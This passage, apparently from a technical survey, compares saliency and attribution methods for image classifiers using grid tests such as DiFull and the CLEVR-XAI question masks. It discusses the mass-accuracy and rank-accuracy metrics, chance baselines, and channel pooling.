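
The top-left head has no connection to the other three photographs, so they cannot influence its logit, and any attribution to them is wrong whatever they show. Disconnecting them is also stricter than blanking them out, since a blank patch can still affect a network through its shape and position.

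Because DiFull is an artificial arrangement, the study also includes a milder test called DiPart. In DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid as one image, and only the pooling and the heads are separate for each cell. A feature near the border of the top-left cell can still respond to pixels just across the border, so some attribution to those pixels may be legitimate. Most methods scored about the same on both tests. The main exceptions were the gradient-based maps, which spread slightly over the border in DiPart.

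The extended study by Rao and colleagues covers seven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 maps per method for each test. For the ordinary grid pointing game, they built 500 two-by-two grids of four different classes and explained all four. For DiFull and DiPart, they built 1,000 grids in which the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, and explained only those two corners. The repeated class distinguishes methods that track the flow of information, which should mark one of the corners, from methods that mark anything resembling the class, which will mark both.

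When an object appears twice in a grid, Grad-CAM marks both copies. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole picture, so it highlights a feature wherever it occurs. Its relatives do the same, except Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately. At the last layer, all of them except Layer-CAM scored lower on DiFull than on the ordinary grid, where no class appears twice. A Grad-CAM map can therefore look convincing but be wrong about which of two dogs a network used.

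Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients are close to perfect on DiFull because they are computed from the derivative of the logit, and cutting the connections makes that derivative zero in the other cells. Occlusion does well for a similar reason, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the logit. The test can expose a method that ignores the network's connections, but passing it is weak evidence that the map is right when the cells are connected.

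RISE does poorly because its random masks cover parts of several photographs at once, so a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it shares a mask with useful pixels in the target cell. About half of its maps were well localised and the rest were noisy. Rao and colleagues used fewer masks (1,000) than RISE's inventors did, but 6,000 masks gave similar results on a subset of the experiments.

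LRP also passes DiFull, but only because of how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra units. One sums all activations from the disconnected cells, and the other sums them with a minus sign. Their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs do not change. But the positive-only rule ignores the negative unit and sends most of the relevance through the positive one, so nearly all of the map lands on photographs that cannot affect the output. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but it proves that the rule can assign relevance to disconnected cells.

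They call DiFull a coarse sanity check and say that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a good method. It doesn't test whether a map marks the right pixels inside the target cell, so a method that highlighted the sky above the goldfish bowl would pass as easily as one that highlighted the fish.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

The Focus scores above compare Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with integrated gradients at the input pixels. Rao and colleagues object that these tasks differ in difficulty. Grad-CAM explains only the short part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while a method applied at the input has to trace the logit back through every layer.

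To compare methods fairly, they split the network into two parts, $f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}(f_{\text{pre}}(x))$, and treat the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as if it were the input image. They can then apply any method at the input, a middle layer or the last convolutional layer, and enlarge the result to the size of the grid.

On the ordinary grid pointing game, the backward methods other than LRP score close to chance at the input, with positive scores almost as likely to fall in a given wrong cell as in the right one. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input do about as well as Grad-CAM, but plain gradients and guided backpropagation remain noisy. Grad-CAM does badly at the input, where its maps mark edges in all four photographs and its median score falls below that of a uniform map. Occlusion improves towards the last layer, and RISE is weak throughout. Much of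 Grad-CAM's advantage in earlier comparisons therefore came from the layer where it was applied, not from the method.

The maps at the input may still contain information about the class despite their near-chance scores. The grid score counts only positive values, and raw gradient maps mix positive and negative values at neighbouring pixels. Suppose the positive values in the target cell add up to 60 and the negative ones to −50, while those in each of the other three cells add up to 50 and −60. The grid score is $60/210$, or 0.29, although the net attribution is $+10$ in the target cell and $-10$ in every other cell.

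Rao and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps, so that neighbouring positive and negative values cancel before the positive ones are counted. With a wide enough blur, integrated gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. On VGG19, the rank correlation between the two methods' grid scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78, so they now tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The widest blur kernel was 257 pixels across, wider than one photograph in the grid, so the blurred map can show which quarter of the picture mattered but not which small object. Blurring also moves some attribution across the borders between photographs in DiFull. Gradient times input improved with blurring on VGG19 but not on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside the network and so scrambles the signs of contributions. Adding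 batch normalisation to a VGG19 removed the benefit there too.

LRP scores well at every layer, but only with suitable settings. The setting that matters most is $\gamma$, which multiplies each positive contribution by $1 + \gamma$ before a unit divides up its relevance. In the earlier example of a sphere that contributes $+3$ and a cube that contributes $-1$, the unit's relevance of 2 divides as follows:

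| $\gamma$ | Sphere | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (epsilon rule) | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 |
| Very large (positive-only rule) | 2.00 | 0.00 |

LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or less, particularly at the input, but did well at the higher values tested, including the common choice of 0.25. Rao and colleagues suggest that stressing positive contributions preserves the signs that the map had at the last layer, where even the epsilon rule localises well. If so, LRP's high score at the input comes largely from the last layer. Achieving that score also means leaving out negative contributions in between, which are part of how the network reached its output.

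### Negative scores and noisy images

The grid score and Focus both throw away negative attribution. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep it. On a mosaic with two target photographs, they count positive attribution as correct on the target photographs and wrong on the others, and negative attribution the other way round. This gives four totals, like the four outcomes of a medical test. Write $TP$ and $FP$ for positive attribution on the target and other photographs, and $FN$ and $TN$ for the size of the negative attribution on each. Then

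$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Precision is the Focus score. Specificity asks how far the attribution on the other photographs counts against the target class.

An easy case used tabby cats and sports cars, and a hard one used Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs. Precision was much lower for the dogs, as expected if the classifier can hardly tell the two breeds apart. No method did well on every measure. B-cos networks, whose architecture yields an explanation directly, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because their maps contain almost no negative values. On ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet50, even the best mean specificity was below 0.6.

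Low specificity is harder to interpret than low precision. A photograph of a cat may be irrelevant to the logit for "sports car", and an accurate map would then leave it blank. If the map has slight positive noise on the cat and no negative values, specificity is zero. Precision can also mislead. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method gets a perfect score if it marks only one pixel and that pixel is in the right photograph.

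They also checked whether the methods rank in the same order on different mosaics, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. For precision with ResNet50, agreement was 0.88 on cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet. With VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. A method that ranks first on one network may therefore not be the best choice for another.

A map can also change when the image changes too little for anyone to notice. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a grid score that small changes cannot alter. They add random noise to the grid 100 times, compute a map each time, and record which pixels are among the top $K$ percent. If a pixel is in the top group with a probability above 0.75, they certify it as important. If it is outside the group equally reliably, they certify it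 as unimportant, and otherwise they give no verdict. The certified score is the share of important pixels that lie in the target cell:

$$cL_i = \frac{\text{certified important pixels in cell } i}{\text{certified important pixels in the whole grid}}$$

With the settings used, the certificates hold at 99.9% confidence for any change to the image of total size up to 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. This limit is very small, allowing a change of 0.10 in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.0001 in every colour value of a 448-by-448 grid.

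Anani and colleagues tested twelve methods on five classifiers, with 100 grids per method. At the input, gradients and integrated gradients got high certified scores on several networks, but those scores rest on very few pixels because almost none could be certified. At the last layer of a ResNet-18, gradients and guided backpropagation produced nearly the same grid-like pattern every time, so their maps were extremely stable but located the target no better than chance. LRP and RISE offered the best balance of stability and localisation.

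RISE does well here, although it failed in the tests by Rao and colleagues. The constant baseline in RISE maps probably explains much of the difference. The ordinary grid score counts any baseline in the other cells as misplaced attribution, while the certified score uses only the ranking of pixels, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the whole map.

The certified score also depends on $K$. RISE, LRP and occlusion came close to a perfect score when $K$ was 10%. If the top-ranked half of the pixels were all certified, even an ideal map could score no more than 0.5, because one cell holds only a quarter of the pixels in the grid. Part of the improvement at small $K$ therefore comes from a higher maximum possible score.

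### Pasted photographs and natural scenes

Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that their mosaics are more natural than images with grey squares or noise. Each quarter is an untouched photograph at the resolution the classifier was trained on, which is a real advantage over tests that damage the image. But the borders are unfamiliar, and so is the combination, because the single-label photographs used to train the classifier rarely show four unrelated subjects at once.

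Grids are also easier than natural scenes. The target fills a quarter of the picture, so even a coarse map can land on it. No object hides part of another, because the photographs don't overlap. Each object has its own background, and attribution to that background counts as correct. This avoids the earlier objection about the car and the road, but it also means that the test can't show whether a map highlights the object or its surroundings. Fresz and colleagues add that if all photographs of a class share a background, a map of the background alone will score well and the bias won't show in the score. In a street scene, a car and a bicycle stand on the same road, so a map that highlights the road would favour neither.

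Gairola and colleagues score ImageNet classifiers on grids. For VOC and COCO, whose photographs already contain several categories, they measure the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes around the target class. Unlike the grids, these photographs have natural layouts and small objects, but scoring them with boxes assumes that the classifier used only what is inside the boxes.

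DiFull can't easily close this gap, because it depends on knowing where one photograph ends and the next begins. Rao and colleagues tested DiFull only on convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. In a transformer, patches from across the image can exchange information at every layer, so separating the cells would change much more of the computation than it does in a convolutional network.

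A grid can test selectivity only between things that the classifier has separate outputs for. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has a logit for a breed of dog but none for "the dog on the left", and DiFull can test whether a map picks out one of two copies only because it gives each cell its own head. Testing whether a map highlights the tiny cyan sphere among several spheres requires giving the model a description of the object as well as the image.

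## How can a question be matched to the objects its explanation should mark?

Visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image, provides such a description. As in the earlier example of the cyan sphere and purple cylinder, a new question changes the target object without changing the image.

Suppose we ask one question about each of the $n$ objects in a scene. The target of one question is then a distractor for the others, so a map can't do well on all of them just because one object is large, central or brightly coloured. If the map is the same for every question, its average mass accuracy is at most $1/n$, because the objects' outlines don't overlap and the shares of the map inside them add up to at most 1.

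Different questions can also have the same answer. If the sphere and the cylinder are both metal, asking about the material of either one gives the same explanation target, the logit for "metal", computed with the same last-layer weights. If the map then moves from the sphere to the cylinder, the change in the question must be the cause. This comparison isn't possible with an ordinary grid of photographs, where the map moves only when we explain a different class.

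Without the question, nothing in the image determines which object is the target. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) reused scenes and questions of this kind for a classifier that sees only the image. The same scene was then labelled "metal" for one question and "rubber" for another, and a classifier trained on these labels reached only about 58% accuracy. Katakam changed the task to deciding which material dominates the scene, and a classifier trained on that task reached about 91.5% accuracy. But the new task has no single target object. Katakam scored the maps against the outlines of all the objects, so the scores measure whether a map avoids the background, not whether it singles out one object from the others.

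### Scenes with a complete list of their contents

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) presents 100,000 computer-drawn images and about a million questions, made to find out which kinds of reasoning VQA models lacked. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours.

Every image starts as a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes and positions and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind others. A generator fills the graph at random with three to ten objects, and the 3D software Blender draws the picture. Objects may partly hide one another but never intersect, and the lights and camera shift slightly from image to image. The generator defines "behind" exactly by projecting the camera's viewing direction onto the floor, and one object is behind another if it lies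 further along that direction.

Because the scene graph contains everything in the image, a computer can answer questions without looking at the picture. Each question comes with a functional program, a sequence of elementary steps that runs on the scene graph. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" the program has six steps:

1. `scene` returns every object.
2. `filter_size` keeps the small ones.
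3. `filter_color` keeps the cyan ones.
4. `filter_shape` keeps the spheres.
5. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on.
6. `query_material` reads off its material.

The generator discards a question as ill-posed if `unique` receives no object or several. So every question of this form has exactly one target object, which the program identifies without a human annotator. The 28 possible answers are the colours, materials, sizes and shapes, the whole numbers from zero to ten, and yes and no.

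A test of explanations also needs a model that uses the image. If most questions about spheres had the answer "metal", a model could answer them from the text alone, and no part of the image would be the right part to mark. Johnson and colleagues rejected some generated questions so that the possible answers were about equally common within each family of similar questions. To check the result, they trained a model given only the question, which got about 50% right on material and size, 33% on shape and 12.5% on colour, the same as guessing.

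### From the program to a mask

Arras and colleagues used CLEVR's generator to make 10,000 new images with outlines for every object. They drew each scene a second time with the lights off and gave each object its own flat colour, so a pixel's colour shows which object it belongs to. The outlines cover only the visible part of an object, without its shadow. They called the dataset CLEVR-XAI (XAI stands for explainable AI).

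Its 39,761 simple questions, about four per image, ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object and mention no others. Each comes with a Single Object mask, which marks the target, and an All Objects mask, which marks every object in the scene. The 100,000 complex questions, ten per image, also involve spatial relations, comparisons and counting, and their programs have up to 24 steps. Arras and colleagues think there is no unique way to decide which objects matter for a complex question, so they built several masks from the sets of objects that the program's steps return.

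One of the sample questions in the documentation of *CLEVR-XAI* is "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program runs as follows:

| Step | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `scene` | every object |
| `filter_material` (metal) | the shiny objects, including a small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder |
| `filter_shape` (sphere) | the small brown sphere |
| `unique` | the small brown sphere |
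| `same_size` | a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small |
| `exist` | yes |

The Unique mask contains the objects returned by all `unique` steps in the program. Here that is only the brown sphere.

For the Unique First-non-empty mask, Arras and colleagues work backwards through the program until they reach a step that returned at least one object, then add that step's objects to the Unique mask. The `exist` step returns an answer and no objects, so they stop at `same_size`. The mask contains the brown sphere, the grey cube, the small purple cylinder and the cyan cube. If the sphere had been the only small object, `same_size` would have returned nothing, and the search would have gone back to the sphere.

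The Union mask contains every object returned by any step after `scene`. This adds the large purple cylinder, included only because it is shiny. The program selects the cylinder while searching for the sphere, but the cylinder's size, shape and colour have no effect on the answer once the sphere has been found.

The All Objects mask covers every object in the scene. In this example, only large matte objects can be in this mask but not in the Union mask, because no step of the program returns them.

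Some programs never use `unique`, so 10,127 of the complex questions have no Unique mask. The related dataset *CLEVR-Ref+* applies the same idea to phrases that refer to objects, and its programs also give the correct objects at each intermediate step. It was designed to test models that find the object a phrase describes, but the same information could serve as a mask for explanations.

### Objects that the program needs and the model may not

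Using these masks assumes that the model uses the same objects as the program, but it doesn't have to. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with two brown cubes. The program has to find the cylinder to choose between the cubes, so the Unique mask would include both the cylinder and the chosen cube. But a model can answer "brown" without finding the cylinder.

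To measure how often early steps are unnecessary, they remove early steps of a program, run the rest on the whole scene and check whether the answer changes. They call the shortest program that still gives the same answer the effective question. In their tests on questions about attributes, models made more errors as the effective question got longer, but the length of the full question made no clear difference, as expected if models skip steps the scene makes unnecessary.

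A model can also use an object's position in the image as a shortcut. One question asks for the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The image has only one purple cube in its lower half, so a model can find the cube without using the sphere. On questions about attributes, the most accurate model in the study did significantly worse once Johnson and colleagues excluded questions that this shortcut solves. The model therefore probably used the shortcut, and an accurate map for such an answer might leave out the yellow sphere.

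Simple questions allow fewer shortcuts, but they still allow some. In a scene with three objects of random material, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the other two share the target's material, in which case a model can answer correctly from any of them. For colour, the chance is 1 in 64.

### The output being explained

The predicted answer's logit, which Arras and colleagues explain, comes from a Relation Network, a model that compares parts of the image in pairs. Convolutional layers turn the image $x$ into features $h_i(x)$ at each position $i$, and a language network turns the question into a vector $q$. The logit of answer $c$ is

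$$S_c(x,q) = g_c\Big(\sum_{i,j} r\big(h_i(x),\, h_j(x),\, q\big)\Big)$$

where $r$ and $g_c$ consist of ordinary fully connected layers. The convolutional features are the same for every question. The question enters in $r$, where it can affect how much each pair of positions contributes. Arras and colleagues describe the hidden layers as modulated by the question, and in this network that is true from $r$ onwards.

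Explaining the predicted answer creates a problem when the prediction is wrong. In one example, the question asks for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and the model answers "brown". All the maps highlight a small brown cylinder nearby and score 0.0 on the ball's mask. Arras and colleagues conclude that the model used the cylinder, in which case the maps are right about the model and the mask marks the wrong object. They therefore compare methods only on questions that the model answers correctly.

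A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the target. A model that read the material of a random other object would still be right about half the time, and one that read the colour would be right about one time in eight. Colour questions are also safer because of where the information is. A model might infer an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask, but Arras and colleagues argue that the colour can be found only on the object. When they repeated their evaluation with colour questions alone, the scores of the three best methods changed by at most 0.02. This supports using the target as ground truth for the other simple questions, although average scores can't rule out exceptions.

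### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Let $R_p \geq 0$ be the score of pixel $p$ and $G$ the set of pixels in the mask. Mass accuracy, which earlier sections used informally, is

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{\text{all } p} R_p}$$

Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has $K$ pixels, we take the $K$ pixels with the highest scores, call this set $T_K$, and compute the share of them that lies in the mask:

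$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Consider an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 in total, with a target of 400 pixels and distractors that cover 1,200 pixels together. A map places 60% of its mass on the target, 35% on the distractors and 5% on the background. These are its mass accuracies and those of three simpler maps:

| Map | Target mask | All Objects mask |
|---|---|---|
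| 60% target, 35% distractors, 5% background | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Even over the whole image | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Even over all objects | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Entirely on the distractors | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the All Objects mask, a map that misses the target completely beats the map that places most of its mass there.

The same map can score differently on the two measures. Suppose the 60% is spread evenly over the target and the 35% evenly over the distractors. Each target pixel then scores about five times as high as each distractor pixel, so the 400 highest pixels are the target's 400 pixels and rank accuracy is 1. If the same 60% instead falls on only 100 of the target's pixels and the other 300 are at zero, mass accuracy is still 0.60, but the top 400 pixels now include 300 from the distractors, and rank accuracy falls to 0.25.

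Outliers in the background lower mass accuracy more than rank accuracy. If a map is perfect except for one background pixel that holds half of its mass, mass accuracy is 0.5 while rank accuracy is 399/400. This fits Arras and colleagues' finding that mass accuracy varies more from question to question. They consider mass accuracy better for detecting a few very high scores in the wrong place, and rank accuracy better for summarizing the overall pattern.

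An older measure corrects for the size of the region. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the average positive score of a pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean score outside}}{\text{mean score inside}}$$

An even map gives a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the box, and the 60% map in the table gives about 0.017 when the target's outline replaces the box. *Analyzing Classifiers* applied the ratio to photographs to find out how much a classifier relied on context, so it treated a high value as a finding about the classifier. Arras and colleagues can use a similar quantity to judge explanations because every CLEVR scene has the same grey floor, which carries no information about the answer. However, the model could still have used a distractor.

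### Why overlap is a different requirement

Intersection over union, the measure for boxes described earlier, needs a threshold to turn the map into a region, and the result depends on that threshold. If the 60% map is spread evenly within each part of the image, a low threshold keeps the whole image and gives 400/16,384, or 0.024. A higher one keeps all the objects and gives 0.25, and a still higher one keeps only the target and gives 1. Mass accuracy needs no threshold and is 0.60 for this map.

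Overlap also penalises a map for leaving out parts of the object that the model didn't use, as in the earlier box test. If the model recognised metal from a bright reflection that covers 100 of the sphere's 400 pixels, an accurate map would have an intersection over union of at most 0.25 but a mass accuracy of 1. Arras and colleagues say that neither of their measures has this limitation.

That is true of mass accuracy but not of rank accuracy. The set $T_K$ has as many pixels as the mask. If rank accuracy is $r$, the two regions share $rK$ pixels and together cover $2K - rK$, so their intersection over union is

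$$\frac{rK}{2K - rK} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

For a single image, rank accuracy is therefore an overlap measure whose threshold makes the marked region as large as the object. A rank accuracy of 0.72 corresponds to an overlap of 0.56. The map of the reflection has only 100 pixels above zero, so the other 300 pixels in the top 400 come from those tied at zero. If the software picks among them at random, rank accuracy is about 0.26.

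The same applies to whole objects in complex questions. If the Unique mask contains a purple cube and a yellow sphere but the model used only the cube, a map that marks only the cube can have a mass accuracy of 1. Its rank accuracy will be lower because the sphere's pixels count towards $K$.

Rank accuracy on the All Objects mask can even give a selective map a lower score than an unselective one. In the example image, a map spread evenly over only the target fills 400 of the 1,600 top places correctly. The other 1,200 places are tied at zero, and breaking the ties at random would put about 90 of them on distractors, for a score of about 0.31. A map spread evenly over all objects would score 1.

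### What score would chance give?

An even map has a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. A random ordering of the pixels has the same expected rank accuracy. The middle column of this table gives that level for the CLEVR-XAI masks, using their average sizes at 128 by 128 pixels. The last column estimates the mass accuracy of a map spread evenly over all the objects, from the ratio of the average mask sizes:

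| Mask | Average number of objects | Average pixels | Even over the image | Even over all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Object | 1 | 428 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| Unique | 2.0 | 837 | 0.051 | 0.32 |
| Unique First-non-empty | 2.5 | 1,042 | 0.064 | 0.39 |
| Union | 4.8 | 1,958 | 0.120 | 0.74 |
| All Objects | 6.5 | 2,650 | 0.162 | 1.00 |

The last column is the baseline for judging selectivity. A mass accuracy of 0.74 would be impressive on the Single Object mask, but a map that doesn't distinguish among objects gets about that much on the Union mask. Each mask for a complex question contains the one before it, so when a question has all of them, a map's mass accuracy can't fall from one row to the next.

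Targets vary widely in size around the averages. Small targets average 189 pixels and large ones 679, but the smallest has 40 and the largest 2,040. The even-map baseline ranges from 0.002 for the smallest target to 0.125 for the largest.

Small masks are also sensitive to how their edges are drawn. CLEVR images are 320 by 480 pixels, but the Relation Network takes 128 by 128, so Arras and colleagues shrink the masks and count every pixel that an object touches, including the blurred border. For a round object of 189 pixels, a ring one pixel wide adds about 50 more. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small tests for attribution methods, widens its masks by three pixels by default, because a network may detect a shape by its edges. In a crowded scene, this margin could include part of a neighbouring distractor.

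Chance levels matter even more when comparing datasets. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses rank accuracy on photographs of pets and on chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The mask covers on average 29.7% of the image in the pet photographs and 1.4% in the X-rays, so a rank accuracy of 0.25 would be below chance on the pets and about 18 times chance on the X-rays.

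We can also estimate the chance score from the map itself. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, scores each attention map against the true region and against shifted and randomly placed copies of that region. This accounts for maps that are concentrated in the wrong place, which comparison with an even map doesn't. In a CLEVR scene, the outline of a distractor would be a stricter control than a random patch of floor, because a distractor looks like an object and only the question makes it the wrong one.

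A study can report mass or rank accuracy without testing selectivity. *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports both on COCO photographs, many of which show several objects, but merges all of an image's annotations into one mask. A map therefore gets the same credit for marking any of the annotated objects, as it does with All Objects.

### From three colour channels to one score

Most attribution methods give every pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue, and some may be negative. Both accuracy measures need a single score per pixel that is zero or positive. Combining the three scores is called pooling, and the evaluation code that Arras released contains six ways of doing it.

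Suppose a map has only two pixels with any score. One is on the target, with channel scores $(2, 2, 1)$, and the other is on a distractor, with $(3, -4, 0)$. The choice of pooling then determines the mass accuracy:

| Pooling | Target pixel | Distractor pixel | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a negative result set to zero | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
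| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 7 | 0.42 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 25 | 0.26 |

Arras and colleagues also try four versions that set negative channel scores to zero before pooling. With the sum of squares, both pixels then get 9 and mass accuracy is 0.5.

No single way of pooling the channels is correct for every method. Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to a change in the output, so a plain sum over the channels keeps their meaning, and the distractor pixel counts slightly against the answer. A gradient measures sensitivity, so a pixel may matter even if its channels have gradients of opposite sign, which would cancel in a sum. Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature, so they tried all ten poolings and reported the best one for each method and measure. The largest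 absolute value worked best for rank accuracy, and the sum of squares, with or without the negative scores, worked best for mass accuracy.

Squaring can raise mass accuracy without changing which pixels rank highest. In the 60% map, each target pixel scores about five times as high as each distractor pixel. After squaring, the ratio is about 26, and mass accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Squaring favours whichever object has the highest scores, so it would lower mass accuracy for a map whose peak is on a distractor. The mass accuracies in the study therefore cannot be compared with shares computed from unsquared scores, such as those from the grids.

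Squaring also makes the methods in the study harder to compare. Grad-CAM already gives one non-negative score per cell, so Arras and colleagues use its map without pooling, while the other methods benefit from squaring. For plain gradients, the best variant squares the derivative, and the pooling then squares it again. Rank accuracy compares Grad-CAM with the other methods more fairly, because squaring a non-negative map doesn't change the order of its scores.

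All ten poolings discard the difference between evidence for an answer and evidence against it. In the earlier LRP example, the sphere contributes $+3$ and the cube $-1$. Pooling by absolute value counts the cube's score as misplaced attribution, even though the cube may in fact have lowered the logit. Cedro and Chlebus propose dual-polarity precision, a measure that keeps the sign. Like the mosaic scores of Fresz and colleagues, it counts positive scores as correct inside the mask and negative scores as correct outside it. Cedro and Chlebus use greyscale images, so each pixel has only one score and no pooling is needed. For a colour image, one would still have to decide whether a pixel with scores $(3, -4, 0)$ is evidence for the answer or against it.

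## Which methods find the object a question asks about?

Arras and colleagues used these masks to compare explanations of one small Relation Network with four convolutional and seven fully connected layers. They trained it on the original CLEVR questions, and it answers 98.2% of the simple CLEVR-XAI questions correctly. Leaving out the questions it gets wrong gives about 39,000 questions.

The comparison covers eleven methods, some of them closely related. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad takes their mean. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. LRP here uses the positive-only rule in every layer except the first, where it uses a rule suited to pixel values. Excitation backprop, which Arras and colleagues list separately, uses the positive-only rule in the first layer too.

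The mean scores below come from the preprint of the study, which a journal published in 2022. The last two rows are estimates based on the average mask sizes.

| Map | Mass, target | Mass, all objects | Target ÷ all | Rank, target | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
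| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
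| Even over all objects | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Even over the image | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

### Finding objects and selecting one

The "target ÷ all" column divides the first mass accuracy by the second. It estimates how much of the attribution on objects falls on the right object, so a method gains nothing there by avoiding the floor. The estimate is only approximate, because it is a ratio of averages. If $m_i$ is the share of the map on the target for question $i$, and $a_i$ the share on all objects, then

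$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,(m_i/a_i)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This ratio is a weighted average of $m_i/a_i$ in which a question counts for less if the map mostly missed the objects. For LRP and integrated gradients, $a_i$ hardly varies (standard deviation 0.03), so the weighting makes little difference. For SmoothGrad, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the ratio is a rougher guide.

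Integrated gradients puts more of its attribution on objects than any other method, but only 73% of that falls on the target, about the same as the plain gradient's 74%. Its higher score on the target mask, 0.71 against the gradient's 0.49, therefore comes from putting less attribution on the floor, not from selecting the target better.

Integrated gradients succeeds with the floor partly because it gives almost no score to pixels that match its baseline. Arras and colleagues got their best results with a baseline of the average colour in the training images, which is close to the grey of the floor. With this baseline, the method could also miss a grey cube. With a black baseline, it scored only 0.27 on the target by both measures, worse than the plain gradient.

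Grad-CAM scores 0.09 because about two thirds of its attribution lies on the floor. A map spread evenly over all the objects would score 0.16. Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy is 0.01, so for half of the questions almost none of its top pixels are on the target. Its map has just 7 by 7 cells in this network. These scores leave out some failures, because Arras and colleagues discarded the questions for which Grad-CAM's map was blank. On simple questions, Grad-CAM ranked last and integrated gradients third. On the mosaics of ImageNet photographs described earlier, by contrast, Grad-CAM did at least as well as LRP, and integrated gradients barely beat an even map.

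Scores also vary widely from question to question, which the averages don't show. The gradient's mass accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.35, against 0.17 for LRP. Arras and colleagues print the maps for three questions on which the network was extremely confident. On one, about the material of a large ball, the gradient scored 0.25, SmoothGrad 0.03 and LRP 0.98. On another, about the material of a large block in a different scene, the gradient scored 0.85, LRP 0.94 and integrated gradients 0.99.

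### Confident answers and large targets

When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and its standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.09. The accuracy of integrated gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The gradient's accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, so its errors seem to have little to do with confidence. The gains for LRP and integrated gradients fit the earlier suggestion that relevance spreads over several objects when the network is less confident. But the network may also be most confident about objects that are easy to see, which would improve the maps for a different reason.

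Size matters much more for the weaker methods. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, which excludes all small objects, the mean scores were:

| Map | Mass, every target | Mass, large targets | Rank, every target | Rank, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
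| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

LRP ranks first regardless of object size or measure, but the order in the middle of the ranking depends on both. On large targets, the plain gradient overtakes integrated gradients and guided backpropagation in mass accuracy but stays behind them in rank accuracy.

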